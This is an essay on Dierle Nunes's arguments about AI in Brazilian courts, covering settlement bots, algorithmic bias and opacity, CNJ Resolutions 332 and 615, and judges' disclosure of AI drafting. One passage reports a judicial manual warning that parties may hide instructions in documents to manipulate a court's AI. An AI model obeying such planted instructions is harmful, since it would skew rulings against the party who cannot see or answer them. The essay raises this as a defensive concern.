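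Nunes responds by setting conditions for courts' use of ODR, which he takes from the legal scholar Quek Anderson. Courts should tell people how it works and what they risk, let them leave the online stage in certain cases, and provide live human help on request. He also cites a debt collection pilot in New York, though he gives no results for it. The pilot was meant to get creditors paid, but it also had to protect consumers' rights and reduce their disadvantage in negotiation.

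Research by Sela suggests that people prefer software while they control the outcome, but prefer a human when a third party will decide. This fits a system in which programs help with diagnosis and negotiation and people take over afterwards. The research offers less evidence on whether participants understood what they were agreeing to, which is the problem with the settlement bots.

Nunes doubts that technology will help the weaker side by itself. He calls the hope that it will put repeat and occasional litigants on an equal footing "romantic", though possible, and expects inequality to grow unless courts make equality an explicit goal. He also disagrees with people who consider technology neutral. He thinks they underestimate flaws in how systems collect and process data, the difficulty of explaining automated decisions, and the advantage of whoever has more information.

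Nunes is equally opposed to rejecting technology. He argues that the change is unstoppable, so if lawyers refuse to study it, the market and those with privileged information will shape it alone. "Unstoppable" is too strong, since a legislature can forbid a court to use a program. But his argument holds on the weaker premise that the change is already happening. Companies already negotiate with consumers through bots outside the courts, and a lawyer who ignores the bots does nothing to help the person receiving the 6,000-real offer.

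## Machines as aids to judges and not as judges

Nunes accepts software that helps people settle a dispute, provided they know what they are agreeing to. A ruling is different because it binds the losing side without its consent. Nunes wrote in 2022 that technology should be "precipuamente auxiliar" ("chiefly auxiliary") in sensitive decisions of this kind. He first raised this concern in a 2018 article with Ana Luiza Marques on biased algorithms and machine decisions.

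In the 2022 article, Nunes lists automated decision-making among the new practices that technology has brought to law. He accepts that an algorithm may assist whoever decides at the end of an online dispute process, but he objects to letting the algorithm make the decision.

### Why a machine should not decide

Nunes starts from the view that courts protect rights through a procedure with guarantees, and do not merely supply a service. Someone who buys a train ticket online cares about the price and whether the ticket works, but a court owes the loser of a lawsuit more than a correct result, including a chance to influence it and reasons for it.

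Nunes weakens this premise a little in the same article. He concedes that Susskind may be right that citizens want only the results courts bring, not the courts themselves, and will switch to anything cheaper or faster that delivers them. If results were all that mattered, an accurate program would be enough. The concession is more convincing for a dispute over a broken lamp than for a judgment that the state will enforce by seizing someone's wages.

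The next premise, drawn from co-participation, is that parties can contest only what they can know and answer. This is why the 2015 Code bars judges from deciding on grounds the parties had no chance to address and requires them to give reasons.

The last premise is Nunes's warning that systems built on large masses of data can generalise wrongly, discriminate, and be opaque. By opacity he means that people do not understand how a system reached its results, which may be because the supplier keeps the method secret or because the model is too complex to trace. He uses the term algorithmic bias, without formally defining it, for distortions that enter when people collect and process data and that can lead to discrimination. If judges in one region used to award poor patients too little for their injuries, a program trained on those awards would probably do the same. His Portuguese gloss of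 accountability covers both giving an account of what one did and answering for the consequences. A person or an institution has to answer for a program, even if the program keeps a log.

A party who loses a case decided by an opaque system cannot tell which fact counted against them, and so cannot rebut it. This wrongs them even if the decision is correct.

The argument is strong against opaque systems but weaker against any system that can explain itself. The title of Nunes's 2023 article with Otávio Morato de Andrade asks whether explainable AI could make algorithmic models more legitimate and reliable. Barroso, a former president of the Supreme Court and the CNJ, and Mello cite the article when they explain machine learning in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Today's language models can also write fluent reasons that respond to each side's arguments, but these explain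 the ruling only if they are the reasons that produced it, which is hard to check.

Nunes also makes an argument that does not depend on opacity. He quotes Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue, who wrote a French book on digital justice, as saying that calculation cannot be the foundation of law. One of their reasons is that mathematicians have known since the 1930s that calculation has internal limits. This reason gives the argument little support, because the theorems concern what formal systems can prove or compute, and a dispute over an unpaid loan is unlikely to involve those limits.

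### Human judges are biased and opaque too

Nunes co-wrote a book on the cognitive biases of judges, so it would be hard for him to present judges as a neutral alternative to software. In the 2022 article he also refers to work by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein on "noise", the unwanted variation between people who judge the same facts. Nobody can observe a judge's reasoning directly, and a judge may sincerely offer reasons that came to mind only after the decision. Developers can at least test a program by running it twice on the same thousand cases and changing only the claimant's address the second time.

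The best reply available to Nunes is that procedural law already treats judges as fallible. A party can challenge a judge's impartiality, demand reasons, and appeal to a panel whose members may see the case differently. Appeals protect people less well if the trial judge and the panel rely on the same model, because the panel may repeat the error. A biased model can also harm people in every court that uses it, rather than in one judge's courtroom. If it is trained on past rulings, it learns from the judges whose biases it was supposed to avoid.

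This is a good case for caution, but it does not show that judges decide better than machines, and Nunes does not compare their error rates. If a well-tested, explainable system made fewer mistakes than judges, Nunes would have to rely on the political premise behind co-participation, that people subject to state power should take part in forming the decision. Some litigants would happily give up that role for a faster and more accurate ruling.

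Human bias is also a reason to let machines check judges. Nunes suggests something close to this when he writes that data analysis could show whether a court's rulings are coherent and how a judge has applied a rule over time. A lawyer could then confront the judge with that record, and the judge would have to respond.

### Two test cases

Nunes recommends using AI to group lawsuits and count those that a precedent will affect, which looks like its safest use in court. One technique he mentions, latent semantic analysis, uses patterns in which words occur together to find similar documents, even if their wording differs. A court choosing a test case on a bank fee might learn that 40,000 suits raise the same question. An error of a few hundred would hardly matter, and both the bank and its customers could use the count in their arguments.

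The risk grows when the court uses the same groups to decide which suits to suspend. Suppose a customer claims that the bank forged a signature, and the program groups the suit with the fee disputes. The court then suspends the case, although the coming precedent will not resolve it. Under the 2015 Code, the parties receive notice of the suspension and can ask the court to resume a case that differs, but a customer whose suit the program overlooked receives no notice.

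Software that searches for precedents has the same weakness. A judge can read the rulings it returns but will not know about any it missed. In their column *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), Barboza and Buss (2026) argue that the CNJ's rules still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

When a generative model drafts a judgment for a judge to sign, the judge still formally decides. But Nunes's earlier point about injunctions was that people tend to justify work already done, and a polished draft is such work. It therefore matters a great deal whether the judge reaches a conclusion before the model writes the draft. In the loan case, a judge might first conclude that the lender's letter defeats the time bar and then ask the model to write up that conclusion, as a clerk would. If the model instead reads the file, leaves the letter out of its summary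 and proposes dismissal, the judge may never learn that the letter exists.

Judges have long signed drafts by their assistants, but signing a model's draft is different. Assistants answer to the judge for careless work, and their mistakes mostly stay in one office. Nunes's premises imply that the signature is a poor test of who decided. It is more useful to ask who first reached the conclusion and whether the judge knew enough of the file to reject it.

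### Public interest technology and Resolution 332

Nunes wants courts to build "public interest technology", a term he takes from an American report. It means the study and use of technology to promote the public good. He contrasts this approach with the habit of treating technology law as a matter of privacy and control over personal data. For example, a company using a settlement bot might handle a consumer's data lawfully and still use what it knows to settle the claim for far too little.

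Nunes's model is public interest litigation, which grew after the Second World War and let minority groups ask courts to reform institutions. Before then, lawsuits had mostly been property disputes between two parties. By analogy, he argues, designers of court software should study its effects on society and build it around citizens and the law. He gives few instructions for doing this, and does not say who would define the public interest when, for instance, a faster system helps most claimants but confuses those who read poorly.

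Nunes called CNJ Resolution 332, which sets out principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, an important but insufficient step. He said the principles had to be applied in practice, from the design of a model to the control of its results. For example, a court could endorse fairness and still buy a program that nobody had tested for it.

### What Resolution 615 changed

Resolution 332 also predated the generative tools that judges now use. According to Tribuna de Minas, the resolution made no provision for AI that drafts rulings. The CNJ (2024) first prepared an amendment, but then replaced the whole text with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which took effect 120 days after publication.

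The new resolution bans courts from using AI whose results nobody can review, or AI that ranks people by their behaviour or social position to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. Courts also may not base rulings on AI that predicts from someone's personality or behaviour that they will commit a crime, or use AI to recognise emotions from biometric data.

Everything else is high or low risk. Grouping suits, summarising documents and finding relevant precedents are low risk. Producing supporting text for a ruling is also low risk if the judge supervises it, gives the instructions and settles the final version. Assessing evidence and concluding how the law or a precedent applies to particular facts are high risk. High-risk systems need an impact assessment and regular audits.

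The resolution separates helping to express a conclusion from reaching one, which roughly matches Nunes's argument. This distinction is hard to enforce, because the same draft is low risk if the judge chose the outcome first and arguably high risk if the outcome came from the model, yet the finished ruling looks identical. The resolution also rates a task as low risk when it only prepares for a high-risk one. Summarising the evidence can therefore avoid the stricter rules for weighing it, even though a summary that omits the lender's letter may decide the case.

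As written, Resolution 615 meets much of Nunes's complaint about its predecessor. Courts must register high-risk projects before development begins, report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and shut down a system if they cannot remove its discriminatory bias. But the court that builds or buys a system makes the first assessment of its risk, and the duty to make results explainable applies only where that is technically possible. A national committee supervises the rules. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society sit on it and may speak, but only the members from the CNJ, the courts and the judges' schools and associations may vote. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) raised the number of CNJ councillors on the committee from two to three.

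The committee's monitoring is not disciplinary, although the committee can refer problems to other bodies. Judges may comply anyway, as Ramos observes in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre inteligência artificial* that they follow CNJ rules almost automatically. He calls the effect "guided" free conviction. His example of enforcement concerns a different rule, the protocol on gender, under which the CNJ voted in 2025 to censure a judge who had let a prosecutor insult women during a jury trial.

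Nunes has made no known public statement on Resolution 615 or on judges' use of generative AI, so it is unknown whether he considers the new rules sufficient. In his known comment on Brazil's general AI bill, number 2,338 of 2023, he predicted heated debate but gave no opinion of the bill. Resolution 615 includes the explainability, audits and human supervision that he supported for the Civil Code, but these are common in AI regulation, so their inclusion is not evidence that he influenced it.

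### How judges use AI, and whether they say so

The pressure to use these tools comes from the caseload. Barroso and Mello report more than 80 million pending lawsuits at the end of 2024, some 39 million new ones that year, and an average duration of four years. By June 2026, the number of pending lawsuits was 75 million, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). Edson Fachin, who heads the Supreme Court and the CNJ, promised that AI would help detect abusive litigation without replacing judges. Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) reports a survey that found AI in 94 per cent of the judiciary, compared with 59 per cent of federal and state public bodies.

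In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), São Paulo judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho says he moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI on its enormous, repetitive workload. He made AI part of his office's routine, but he insists that the staff check everything and denies that this is blind delegation. Checking takes time, however, and he adopted AI to save time.

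Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, describes a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges that allows AI to be used in almost every step of preparing a ruling, from summarising the file to revising the text. The judge must still weigh the evidence and choose the outcome. The manual warns against invented case law and software that presents one side's allegations as established facts. It also covers a newer danger, that a party may hide instructions in a document to manipulate the court's AI, which the other side cannot answer.

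Under Resolution 615, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it. The court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics and possible audits, but the resolution does not expressly entitle the parties to see the record for their own case.

In December 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported CNJ data showing that judges' use of AI had risen sharply and that only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose it. The other 94.5 per cent are not necessarily concealing something, because judges who never use AI have nothing to disclose and others may disclose it occasionally. Judges who use AI without disclosing it are also within the rules.

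One defence of the rule is that a ruling's validity depends on its reasons. If a ruling ignores a decisive argument, the loser can appeal under Article 489 regardless of who wrote it, and compulsory disclosure might encourage appeals against sound rulings. This defence is persuasive when AI only corrected the grammar, but less so when it summarised the evidence or proposed the outcome, because parties who do not know this have no reason to look for the kind of mistake a model makes. A sentence in the ruling disclosing this use would take the judge little effort, and it would prompt the lender's lawyer to check whether the letter ever reached the judge.
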